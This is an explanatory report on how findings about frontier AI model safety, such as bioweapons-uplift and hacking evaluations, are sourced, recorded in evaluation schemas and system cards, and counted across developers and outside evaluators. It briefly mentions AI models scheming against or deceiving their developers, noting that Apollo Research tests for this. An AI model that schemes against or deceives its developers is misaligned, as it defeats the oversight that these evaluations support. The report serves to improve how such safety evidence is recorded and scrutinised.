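# How evidence about AI model safety is sourced, recorded, combined and reused

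## Who produces evidence about a model's safety

Before a company releases a large AI model, it usually tests whether the model could help someone do serious harm or cause harm that nobody intended. It reports the testing and its conclusions in a system card, published with the model (some developers call it a model card). Every conclusion in the card rests on findings, each of which is one reported result of a test, study, review or observation that bears on the model's safety. A single conclusion may rest on a dozen findings from people with quite different access to the model and different stakes in the outcome.

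In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, the developer Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 does not cross a threshold named CB-2. A model would cross CB-2 if a well-resourced team developing a new chemical or biological weapon could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. A lower threshold, CB-1, covers help with known weapons, and Anthropic already treats its recent models as having reached it.

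### The findings beneath one conclusion

Some findings come from automated tests. The software that runs a test, called a harness, sends the model prompts, supplies tools and scores the answers. In one such test, the model had to predict how well RNA sequences would perform and then design better ones. Its prediction score was above the 90th percentile of the 57 people who had attempted the task since 2018. On a multiple-choice virology test with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221.

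Taken alone, these numbers suggest danger. The case that the model is below CB-2 comes mainly from expert probing, in which specialists worked through weapons scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant the insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. The reviewers found that it rarely produced new ideas, went along with badly framed questions and presented guesses as figures. Anthropic treated such weaknesses as disqualifying.

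A human trial measures what people achieve with the model's help. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and the Frontier Design Group paired five biologists with experts in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the generalists' plans from those of the plant pathologists, and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. This finding is in some tension with the overall conclusion, though the specialists did catch technical details that the model missed. Every team had the model, so the exercise could not directly measure how much the model added. An earlier Anthropic trial, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises, did have a comparison group. Groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a bioweapon, some with only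 basic internet resources and some with a version of Claude without safeguards.

Two further kinds of finding, document review and observation of use, support a different conclusion in the same card, that Mythos 5.1 cannot yet automate AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, interviewed an employee, and added a few tests of its own. Anthropic gave most weight to its own staff's daily work with the model before release, in which the model did not seem close to replacing senior researchers. Such observation is hard for an outsider to repeat because it has no fixed task or score.

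### The producers

Findings from the model's developer are first-party evidence. Anthropic, for example, ran most of the evaluations in its card in-house. A developer knows its own system best and can test versions that outsiders never see, but it also has a commercial interest in favorable results.

Third-party evidence covers findings from anyone else. Many of these findings come from evaluators whom the developer invites. METR focuses on how far models can work autonomously, Apollo Research on whether they scheme against their developers, and SecureBio on biology. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, in cash or in credits for using its models, and never makes payment depend on the result; some assessors decline it. SecureBio asks some firms to cover its costs and takes no funding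 in other engagements. An evaluator that refuses payment can still have an incentive to stay on good terms with developers. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes METR's disclosure that it has such an incentive because it gets access to unreleased models and can use products without paying for all the computing power. The consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic has engaged as an evaluator, also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses.

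Governments also test models, chiefly through the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on UK AISI's testing and another on expert probing with CAISI. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) reproduces a reply in which OpenAI listed both institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers of its o3 model. OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints (versions of a model saved during or after training) as well as launch candidates. A government institute has no product to sell and may have classified knowledge that a developer lacks, but it still needs the developer to give it access to an unreleased model.

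Academics, civil society groups and individual researchers can study a model without the developer's permission once it is released. They can test the public product, download the model if the developer has published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or examine the published evidence. They also do not need the developer's approval for what they write. However, they generally start after the release decision and test the model with safeguards in place, which may hide what the underlying model can do.

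### Where first and third party run together

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety created the virology test in the Mythos 5.1 card, but Anthropic ran it and had recently updated the implementation. For the RNA task, Anthropic ran the model on a challenge from Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, and sent the outputs back to Dyno for grading. In the earlier bioweapons trial, the participants came through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor, and Deloitte did the grading. "First-party" is a fair label for these findings because a developer obtained and reported them. But the label alone doesn't show what outsiders contributed, so it is more informative to name who built, ran and graded each test.

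Outside evaluations can also involve the developer. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own suite of software tasks, and opened its report with a notice that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published require assessors to get written approval before publishing, and treat outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says the review is a check on confidentiality and accuracy. SecureBio lets developers point out confidential business information but does not let them redact results to hide poor performance. OpenAI's excerpts are only illustrative, so SecureBio may well have negotiated other terms. A reader cannot tell from the words "independent evaluation" which rule applied.

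The developer also sets how much time an outside evaluator gets. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in five business days but got four, according to NPR, which cites SecureBio's disclosure. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit the time it had.

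In the newest arrangement, outside assessors work inside the AI company. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI specified four areas of testing and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. In November it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first "embedded assessors". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on need, they may receive source code, training data and conversations with engineers, among other things. This is far more access than a tester gets through an ordinary connection to the model.

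OpenAI kept some control over the assessors it gave access to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research has a list of pre-approved employees to talk to, and that OpenAI can redact confidential material before publication. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI conceded a narrower scope than METR had proposed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Both sides have a point, because an embedded assessor can see more than an outside academic but be less free to report it.

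### What outside assessment is for

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, sorts outside assessments by purpose. It distinguishes confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. The assessor may attempt a replication, which is running a test again to check an earlier finding, or may review the method without running anything. A broader review examines the reasoning that led from the evidence to a decision. That reasoning is sometimes set out in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI sought a review of its method before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss model. It had trained the model further to find out whether an attacker could raise its capabilities in biology or cyberattacks to a dangerous level. Few outsiders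 had the resources to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked assessors to examine its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. Reviewers who don't run the test themselves can notice that it measures the wrong thing, but they would struggle to catch a mistake in how it was run.

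In a robustness assessment, the outsider examines the same safety question using a different method. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio had its own biologists question the model. They found that it gave experts meaningful help on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses but still needed human judgement. SecureBio also tested the model's safeguards after a limited release. Agreement between different methods is stronger evidence than the same result from repeating one method, because a flaw in the first test may not affect the second. The Forum also allows a sufficiently independent team inside the developer to do this work, so a robustness assessment is not necessarily third-party.

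In supplementation, outsiders provide skills or capacity that the developer lacks. OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to try their own biological scenarios on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and to score how much the models would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI used the scores in its assessment, but nobody asked the panel to judge whether that assessment was right. An acknowledgement of such help in a system card therefore does not show that outside experts checked the developer's assessment.

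### Four questions to ask of any finding

Descriptions of safety evidence often do not distinguish between who produced a finding, who checked it, who relies on it, and whether it was positive, negative or missing. An evidence table can keep these separate by listing each safety conclusion with the findings it is based on and the source of each finding.

A finding's provenance is who produced it, on which model version, how, and with what access and interests. SecureBio gives much of this for GPT-5.5 in a few lines, stating that it tested two pre-release checkpoints from 2 to 9 April 2026 with the developer's biological content filter switched off. The Mythos 5.1 card is less consistent. Anthropic says when introducing its summary that it ran all the section's evaluations on the final version, but a few pages later explains that the human participants generally used an earlier checkpoint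 without harmlessness safeguards. That checkpoint was a good choice for elicitation, the effort to get a model to show the most it can do in a test, because a model that refuses dangerous questions shows very little. But Anthropic suspects that some weaknesses were more pronounced in this checkpoint, and its argument that the model stays below CB-2 relies heavily on those weaknesses. Without a record of the version tested, a reader would assume that failings observed in the earlier checkpoint had been observed in the released model. Anthropic says that the difference between the versions modestly reduces its confidence.

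Readers can easily mistake outside participation in testing for an outside check of the findings. Anthropic's section on chemical and biological risk names several organisations that built, ran or graded tests, but none that reviewed the CB-2 conclusion. On AI research, Anthropic's summary describes METR's findings as consistent with Anthropic's own assessment, but METR added in a footnote that it had not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

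Reliance means basing a conclusion on evidence that someone else produced, whether or not anyone checked it first. METR relied on Anthropic's benchmark scores and answers, and Anthropic then cited METR's conclusion in support of its own. METR's own tests added new evidence, but a reader who treated the two conclusions as independent confirmations would count some of the evidence twice.

An error in a safety finding can also spread to conclusions that rely on it. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical and biological risk than the earlier Mythos 5, so a mistake about Mythos 5 could carry over to Opus 5. This is a form of reuse, which means using an existing finding for a new purpose, model version or reader instead of running the test again. Whole tests are also reused. SecureBio's virology test appears in Anthropic's cards and in the outside evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5,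 and SecureBio is to integrate it into the European Commission's assessment framework. If someone found a flaw in the test, reviewers would need a record of who relied on it to know which conclusions to reopen.

A positive result means that a test found the capability, behaviour or weakness it was meant to detect. OpenAI drew a positive conclusion about GPT-6 Astra from automated benchmarks and expert assessments, placing the model at its Critical threshold for cyberattack. A negative result means that the test was run but did not find what it was meant to detect. Its strength depends on how well the test could have detected it, and developers can be tempted to read too much into a negative result. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its statement of limitations to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.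 Results can also be inconclusive. Anthropic classed a test of Mythos 5.1's ability to run influence campaigns this way because the test appeared too easy for the model and measured its effect on simulated people.

A result can be missing because nobody ran the test or because nobody reported it, and in public it can look just like a negative result. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded a human uplift trial for Anthropic and "None" for six other developers. Readers cannot tell from "None" whether a company ran no trial or ran one and kept it private. Companies do have reasons to withhold some results, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) proposes sharing some biological results only with trusted experts and keeping others private, because they could help an attacker. Any tests SecureBio dropped when its time with Astra shrank are also missing, and their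 absence is not evidence in the model's favour. A developer can remove the ambiguity with as little as a sentence saying which tests it did not run and why. Anthropic, for example, wrote that it had not run its older automated tests of AI research on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already passed the highest human scores on many of them.

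## How the source of a finding is recorded

System cards usually record the source of a finding in prose, so a reader may have to search several pages to learn which version of a model was tested. Leaderboards and academic papers have their own formats, and many leave out details that affect the result. For example, Meta's LLaMA 65B model has published scores of both 63.7% and 48.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A blog post later explained that the scores differed because they came from different evaluation harnesses.

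*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared format that would keep such details next to the score. It describes a project of the EvalEval Coalition, a community of more than 500 people who research AI evaluation. The project consists of a schema (a list of fields with rules for filling them in), a public database of records that follow it, and software that converts the logs of three common harnesses into records. Contributors can also enter results from papers and leaderboards. The schema has few compulsory fields because a stricter one would have excluded many existing results.

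### What a record contains

A record covers one run of an evaluation on one model. It begins with the schema version, an identifier, and the record's creation time. The time of the test is a separate, optional field, because a contributor who copies a score from a leaderboard may not know when the test took place.

The source metadata records where a result came from. Contributors set its `source_type` field to one of two values: `evaluation_run` for results taken directly from test logs, or `documentation` for results taken from a paper or leaderboard. A copied score may be accurate, but the contributor can only pass on the settings that the publication reported.

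The `evaluator_relationship` field records the evaluator's relationship to the model. Batzner and colleagues list three values: `first_party` for the developer, `third_party` for an independent party, and `self` for the people who contributed the record. The value `self` is ambiguous because a contributor might work for the developer or for anyone else. Version 0.2.0 of the schema file has `collaborative` and `other` instead of `self`, and *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) also lists `collaborative`. This value suits joint evaluations better, but it could cover both a developer that only supplied access and one that helped design the test. Batzner and colleagues describe version 0.2.2, so it is safest to interpret the field using the schema file for the version given in the record.

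None of these values shows who built the test, so SecureBio's virology test counts as first-party when Anthropic runs it. In the schema comments collected in the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, one reviewer asked why the field covers only the model and not the dataset's creators. Another suggested recording the names of the evaluator, the dataset's creator, the model's creator and the contributor. Readers could then work out the relationships, although contributors would probably write the same organisation's name in several ways.

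The model information consists of the developer, the model's name and how the evaluator ran it, either through a hosted service or with software on their own computers. Identical weights can produce different answers on different services. Names can also be less precise than they look, since only some include a release date. An outsider who tested an early checkpoint might have to describe it in an open field for additional details. A separate field gives the harness and its version, which would have shown at once why LLaMA 65B had two scores.

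The generation settings describe how the evaluator got answers from the model. They include the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum length of an answer. For an agent, meaning a model that uses tools over many steps, the record can also list the tools, the isolated environment it worked in, and limits on its time, messages and tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). All these settings affect elicitation. A contributor who doesn't know a setting should leave it out instead of entering a default, because readers could mistake the default for the setting that was actually used.

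Each result has a score and an explanation of what the score means, including whether lower is better. A score of 0.31 is good on a measure of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on some coding tests. Which direction to record is less obvious for tests of dangerous capabilities. A high score on a hacking test shows greater skill but also raises a safety concern, so the record needs to describe the metric as well as its direction.

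Two metrics can also share a name. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It equals e^(L/N), where L is the model's total error and N is the length of the text, which some researchers count in tokens and others in words. Batzner and colleagues calculated both versions for Llama-2-7B from the same total error and got 5.47 using tokens and 8.79 using words. A reader comparing perplexity across two papers could easily mistake that gap for a difference between models.

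The schema accepts ratings as well as continuous scores, so the ratings from 0 to 4 that experts gave Mythos 5.1 would fit, with a label for each level. METR's interview with an Anthropic employee produced no score, so it would not fit. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that their schema works best for text-based tests of a single model, which leaves out much of the evidence in a system card.

An optional companion file holds instance-level data, with an entry for each question or task that gives the prompt, the model's answer and the score. Batzner and colleagues used such files to compare their own runs of 14 benchmarks on three models with the official results from HELM, a common harness. On one benchmark, both sets of 1,000 questions had the same identification numbers, but none of the questions matched. A change in a data-processing library had altered the order of the rows from which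 HELM drew its sample. Batzner and colleagues could detect the mismatch because each entry also has a hash, a short code computed from the text of the question and its correct answer.

On another benchmark, a model called Pythia had an official score of zero. In the instance-level data, its recorded answers were blank. Pythia had begun each answer with a line break, which the harness treated as a stop signal, discarding everything after it. Someone who saw only the zero would have concluded that Pythia could not do the task. Batzner and colleagues could see the blank answers in the records, but had to trace the cause through HELM's own files.

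### Why every run has its own permanent record

Each run gets a random identifier, even if the database already holds a run with the same model, test and settings. A repeated test can give a different result, and the repetition is also evidence. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge whose settings allow a lot of randomness, only about 92% of the individual scores matched between the official run and the new one. Treating runs with identical settings as a single evaluation would merge these two and hide a replication. The project's software warns about likely duplicates but accepts them, so analysts have to decide which records to count separately.

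Once the project accepts a record, nobody may change its contents. Suppose a regulator cites a score of 12% and a contributor later finds that it should be 21%. If the contributor edited the record, anyone who followed the citation would find a number the regulator never saw. The contributor instead adds a new record, and the old one gets a pointer to it. A result that came from faulty data stays in the database with a retraction notice and a brief reason. Reviewers can then look for conclusions that relied on it, if the people who drew them cited the record's identifier. The rules are still a proposal, because the project had not yet had a dispute over its data when Batzner and colleagues wrote them.

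Keeping every record does not settle who is right. Batzner and colleagues imagine an agent's developers complaining that a leaderboard tested the agent with an outdated harness. The maintainers would keep the leaderboard's record, mark it as disputed, and invite the developers to submit a new run, without ruling on which result was correct.

### How Evaluation Cards uses the records

Evaluation Cards, a website from the same coalition, combines these records with descriptions of benchmarks and models. Ghosh and colleagues designed it after reviewing 52 papers on evaluation practice and refined it through interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists.

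The site places every score on a path with up to five levels. A family is a group of related benchmarks, and a composite is a collection that someone presents together, often with an overall score. Below these are the individual benchmark, a split (one part of the benchmark) and the metric. Ghosh and colleagues use the example of a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics tests. The path goes from that family through a composite by the company Artificial Analysis to the MATH-500 benchmark, its advanced mathematics split and accuracy as the metric. The score therefore covers only one part of one benchmark, not the whole family. On a safety benchmark, the same structure would show whether a good score covered every category of risk or just one.

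The site also matches different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", so that the model's results appear under one heading. This is risky for safety evidence because a name with a date can refer to a particular version, and findings about one version may not hold for another.

Evaluation Cards then computes four signals. One of these, reproducibility, concerns whether someone else could run the test again. The software looks for the temperature and the maximum answer length and, for agents, the harness, the evaluation plan and its limits. It produces a flag and a list of missing fields, and nearly all the public results on the site lack at least one field. A result with every field may still not be exactly repeatable, because the check ignores the hardware and the random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices). It also ignores whether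 outsiders can access the model, although lack of access is often the bigger obstacle for unreleased checkpoints.

Reporting completeness is a score from 0 to 1 for how fully a benchmark is documented. It depends on how many of 28 fields, including the benchmark's goals, scoring and known limitations, contain information. The score measures only the amount of documentation, so a badly designed test could score 1 if it is thoroughly described.

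To show provenance, the software reads the evaluator's relationship from the record and adds risk labels from an automatically generated description of the benchmark. The output shows who reported the result, whether more than one party has reported on the same model, benchmark and metric, and what risks the benchmark carries. Any error in the relationship field carries over into the output.

The software can assess comparability only when at least two reports cover the same model, benchmark and metric. It flags a difference of more than 5% between setups or between parties, and lists the settings that differ. A single threshold doesn't suit every test, because chance produces larger differences on shorter tests. If a model has an even chance of getting each question right on a 50-question test, two runs with identical settings would differ by about 8 percentage points on average. On a test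 of 10,000 questions, a gap of 2 points would probably be real, but the software would not flag it.

Ghosh and colleagues chose not to turn the signals into grades or pass marks. Researchers can see which settings are missing, while other readers see a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." According to the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, the site keeps first-party and third-party results in separate rows and never estimates a score that a developer did not publish, so an empty cell marks a missing result.

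### Templates for human readers

Machine-readable records are good at holding scores and settings, but readers also need to know much about the context of an outside evaluation. Staufer, Yang and colleagues proposed Audit Cards in 2025 as a template for recording this context. An Audit Card covers the auditor's identity, the scope of the evaluation, its methodology, the auditor's access to resources, the integrity of the process, and the arrangements for review. SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra would come under access to resources, and OpenAI's right to approve METR's text would come under the integrity of the process.

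STREAM is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in the reports that developers publish with their models. It covers topics such as elicitation, human comparison scores and how the results affected the developer's conclusions. In comparing reporting tools, Ghosh and colleagues do not credit either Audit Cards or STREAM with a format for data from individual runs. The templates and the machine-readable records therefore complement each other, and an evaluator could reasonably fill in both.

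The Canadian AI Safety Institute's guidance for evaluators covers what to withhold as well as what to share. For example, a complete set of prompts and answers from a test on biological weapons could help people who want to make them. Every Eval Ever allows an evaluator to publish the overall result without the instance-level file. Its schema also has a field for the file's checksum, a code that changes if anyone alters the file. An evaluator could publish the checksum and give the file only to trusted reviewers, who could use the checksum to confirm they had received the original.

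### A worked example

Suppose an invented evaluator, Fernhill Labs, tests Alder-2, a model from an invented developer called Alder, to find out whether it can break into computer systems without human help. Fernhill gives the model 200 tasks and runs them with Inspect AI, a harness from UK AISI. A full record, with the field names in plain English, might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
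| Schema version | 0.2.2 |
| Identifier | Random code for this run |
| Date of test | 3 March 2026 |
| Date of record | 20 March 2026 |
| Source type | `evaluation_run` |
| Source organisation | Fernhill Labs |
| Evaluator relationship | `third_party` |
| Harness | Inspect AI, with its version number |
| Model | Alder-2, checkpoint of 1 March |
| How Fernhill ran the model | Alder's hosted service |
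| Generation settings | Temperature 1.0; up to 8,000 tokens per answer |
| Evaluation plan | One attempt per task, with a command line and a web browser, in an isolated environment |
| Limits | 100 messages and 2 million tokens per task |
| Metric | Share of tasks solved, from 0 to 1; a higher score means greater hacking ability |
| Score | 0.03 (6 of 200 tasks); 95% confidence interval from 0.014 to 0.064 |
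| Instance-level data | 200 transcripts, available to trusted reviewers; checksum published |
| Additional details | Safeguards off; ten working days of access; fixed fee from Alder; Alder could remove confidential information but not results |

A reader can tell that Alder-2 solved few of these tasks when it had up to 100 messages for each, and that the developer paid for the test but did not run it. To judge whether the tasks resemble real attacks, the reader would need the benchmark's documentation.

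If the record left out the limits, it would still show a score of 3% and pass the project's automatic checks, because the field is optional. But the reader wouldn't know whether Alder-2 was unable to solve the tasks or ran out of time. If Fernhill had stopped every attempt after five messages, the result would be weak evidence about what a patient attacker could do with the model. If another evaluator later tested Alder-2 and got 20%, nobody could tell whether the first test had been too short. Evaluation Cards would flag the missing limits under reproducibility.

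Restoring the limits and instead removing the description of the evaluator's relationship to Alder leaves the technical conclusion intact, since Alder-2 still solved 3% of the tasks with up to 100 messages for each. But the reader loses the basis for treating the result as third-party evidence. Fernhill is still named, but a reader who has never heard of it cannot rule out that Alder owns it. The relationship is a compulsory field in version 0.2.0 of the schema, so software would reject a record without it. No software checks a system card in this way, and a developer could write that it "tested the model with Fernhill Labs" without explaining what either company did.

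### Gaps in the record of who tested

The person who submits a record chooses the relationship label. Automatic checks can confirm that the label is on the permitted list, but not that it is true. The EvalEval Coalition offers a "verified" mark for results that an organisation submits through its own account on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. The mark helps protect against impostors, but it does not show that the organisation was independent of the developer or ran the test properly.

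The lack of a dedicated field for funding is a more serious omission. Fernhill had to disclose its fee under additional details, where software cannot easily compare it with other evaluators' arrangements. Every Eval Ever accepts a new field if someone already reports the information, most contributors think it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and others are likely to be able to report it. Funding arguably qualifies, since SecureBio and METR already disclose such financial interests. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents OpenEval, another schema with a similar gap, which requires the benchmark's version but leaves the contributor's affiliation optional.

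An evaluator's sources of income can affect its work in ways that the technical settings do not show. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) compares evaluators that depend on revenue from developers with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies to rate their securities. The comparison is a reason to ask about funding, but it is not evidence that any AI evaluator has changed a score.

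A funding field would not reveal selective reporting either. The same paper notes that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. In simulations by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points. Even if every variant's record were accurate, a reader who saw only the best one would overestimate the model. To prevent this, an evaluator would have to report how many variants it had tested.

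Republication can also make a copied score look like a second source. Suppose Alder publishes a score for Alder-2, and LLM Stats, a website that collects scores from elsewhere, repeats it. A contributor then copies the number from LLM Stats and labels it as third-party. Evaluation Cards could now show two parties reporting on the model. Their scores would match exactly, so the comparability signal would not flag them, and a reader might mistake the copy for a successful replication.

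Members of the EvalEval Coalition were still discussing inconsistent relationship labels in July 2026. One proposal would base the label for scores from LLM Stats on who originally produced the score, while still recording that LLM Stats had passed it on. That seems right, because passing on a score adds no evidence about the model.

A link to the original record would also help, but it can disappear when someone copies a score to another website. A score on a Hugging Face model page must include the benchmark, the task and the value, but the link to its source is optional. The EvalEval Coalition's conversion software fills in the link, but someone who enters the score by hand may leave it out. The next person to copy the score then couldn't easily tell that it and the original score came from the same run.

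## What public records show about who tests

Nobody keeps a full register of the tests that developers and outsiders run on AI models, so researchers have counted what appears in public documents. Who appears to do most of the testing can depend on the source, because system cards and score databases record different things. Developers produced about two-thirds of the evaluations in system cards, while outsiders produced more than nine-tenths of the results in a large public database of scores.

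### What system cards contain

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traces every evaluation in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 external ones, or just over two per card. The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, so there are fewer outside evaluators than external evaluations.

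An internal evaluation can use a test that outsiders built, such as SecureBio's virology test. A count that credits each test to a single evaluator does not show the outsiders' contribution.

Counting evaluations also gives each the same weight, so a multiple-choice test that software finishes in an hour counts as much as a human trial that takes weeks to organise. A low outside share can therefore hide an important outside contribution. In its review of tests for dangerous capabilities, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that one developer's evidence on deception and scheming came only from Apollo Research. Without Apollo's work, the developer's outside share would have been slightly lower, but the developer would have had no evidence on that risk.

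### What score databases contain

By contrast, most results in the database behind Evaluation Cards come from third parties. When Ghosh and colleagues analysed it in June 2026, the database held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, contributed by 30 organisations. OpenAI had reported 27 (13%) of the 213 results for GPT-5. By November, the Evaluation Cards website covered 134,652 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, of which 92% were third-party and 8% first-party.

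Most results in the database come from third parties, largely because one third party can test hundreds of models on the same benchmark, while a developer mostly tests its own. Of the 401 models in the database with results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, 383 had only third-party results, six had only a developer's result, and 12 had both.

Suppose the system card for a model called Alder-2 cites ten evaluations, seven run by its developer, Alder, and three by outsiders, so 70% are first-party. After the release, a university group runs the model on 60 public benchmarks. In a database that includes all 70 results, the first-party share falls to 10%, even though Alder has done the same amount of testing and the new scores may not check any of its seven results.

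A system card mainly describes what the developer knew at release, including results from private tests, human trials and expert probing. The database consists mostly of scores on public benchmarks and keeps growing after release. The system card count is therefore more relevant to what a release decision was based on, while the database is more useful for finding out whether anyone outside the company has published a score since.

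In the database, Ghosh and colleagues found that results reported only by the developer made up 15.1% for agentic benchmarks and 12.5% for general ones, but just 0.8% for safety benchmarks. An AI model sorted the benchmarks into these categories using only their names, and the researchers corrected some of its choices. They limited the safety category to tests of things like harm avoidance and toxic language. Many of the tests behind a conclusion such as Anthropic's on CB-2 never appear in a public database, so the 0.8% figure is a poor guide to who produces that kind of evidence.

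### How often a second organisation reports

Third-party results are plentiful, but few can be compared with anyone else's. Ghosh and colleagues counted 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, of which 98.2% had only one reporting party, leaving roughly 900 with a second report. "Party" seems to mean an organisation, since only 180 pairs had results from both a developer and a third party. Most second reports therefore come from one outsider repeating another outsider's test rather than checking a developer's.

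A second organisation is also more likely to report a model's result when the test is popular. On MMLU-Pro, 166 of the 401 models had results from at least two organisations. A new or specialised safety test is much less likely to have several testers, even though a mistake in it could matter more.

For the 180 pairs with both kinds of report, Ghosh and colleagues checked whether each side had recorded the basic reproducibility fields, temperature and maximum answer length. On average, third parties had filled in 16.6% of these fields and developers 0.0%, so an outsider trying to repeat the developers' tests would have had to guess both settings.

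Part of this gap may come from how results reach the database. Software can copy settings from an evaluator's test logs, but a person entering a developer's score from a blog post may overlook settings published elsewhere. The EvalEval Coalition treats an empty field as a claim that nobody made rather than an error. The 0.0% therefore shows that the settings were missing from the database, but it is weaker evidence that developers never published them.

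Missing settings are common throughout the database. In June, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic field. In November, the share with an undisclosed setup item was 78%, according to the website. The database had grown considerably by then, so the lower figure does not show that reporting improved. New contributions could have changed the average without anyone documenting older tests better.

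### Why two disagreement rates differ

When several organisations do report on the same model and benchmark, Ghosh and colleagues give two very different figures for how often they disagree. One is 7.2% and the other is 51.9%. Both use the same threshold, which flags a group of scores if

(highest score − lowest score) / (range of the metric) > 0.05.

On a test scored from 0 to 100, this means a gap of more than five points. The two figures differ because they are percentages of different quantities.

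Of the roughly 900 pairs with more than one reporting party, about 65 (7.2%) diverged. A pair counts as divergent if its scores differ by more than the threshold on at least one metric.

The 51.9% is the share of metric groups that exceeded the threshold, 94 of only 181. A metric group contains scores from several organisations for the same model, benchmark, part of the benchmark and metric, so the scores can be compared directly. One pair can contain several groups, so 94 divergent groups can fit into about 65 pairs.

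Even if each of the 181 groups belonged to a different pair, more than 700 of the 900 pairs would have no scores to compare. A pair could lack comparable scores if, for example, one organisation reported a score for a whole benchmark and the other reported a score for only its algebra questions. These pairs are included in the total used to calculate the 7.2%, but they can never be flagged as divergent. Among the remaining pairs, at least a third diverged.

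The 51.9% is therefore a better guide than the 7.2% to how often comparable scores differ, but it rests on a small and unrepresentative sample. The 7.2% does not mean that evaluators agree 93% of the time. The formula is also more likely to flag groups with more reporters, because it uses only the highest and lowest scores.

Some gaps between reported scores are large enough to change a reader's view of a model. Three organisations reported GPT-5 scores on MATH-500, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. On MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. But Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the software may have grouped different models under the same name. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that similar errors in matching benchmarks can inflate the disagreement rate.

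### What developers report about social impacts

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares developers' and outsiders' reporting on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. This comparison can show whether the two groups examine the same risks, which counting scores cannot. The paper uses 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release. The abstract describes all 248 as third-party, but according to a footnote, 211 were fully third-party, 17 came from developers writing about their own models, and 20 were a mixture.

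The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on each topic. A report got 0 for not mentioning an evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64.

Part of this difference comes from how the researchers found the reports. They searched for third-party studies separately for each topic and kept only peer-reviewed papers. A paper that turned up in a search for bias evaluations was almost certain to contain one, whereas a developer's report scored 0 for every topic it left out. The comparison shows that outsiders describe the evaluations they publish in much more detail than developers do, but not that a typical outsider covers more topics.

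Developers and outsiders gave the most consistent attention to sensitive content, such as hate speech. Only 15 of the 186 developer reports mentioned data and moderation labour, and outsiders hardly covered it either. Independent researchers can test a released model for bias, but they cannot find out how many people labelled its training data, or what those people earned, unless the developer tells them.

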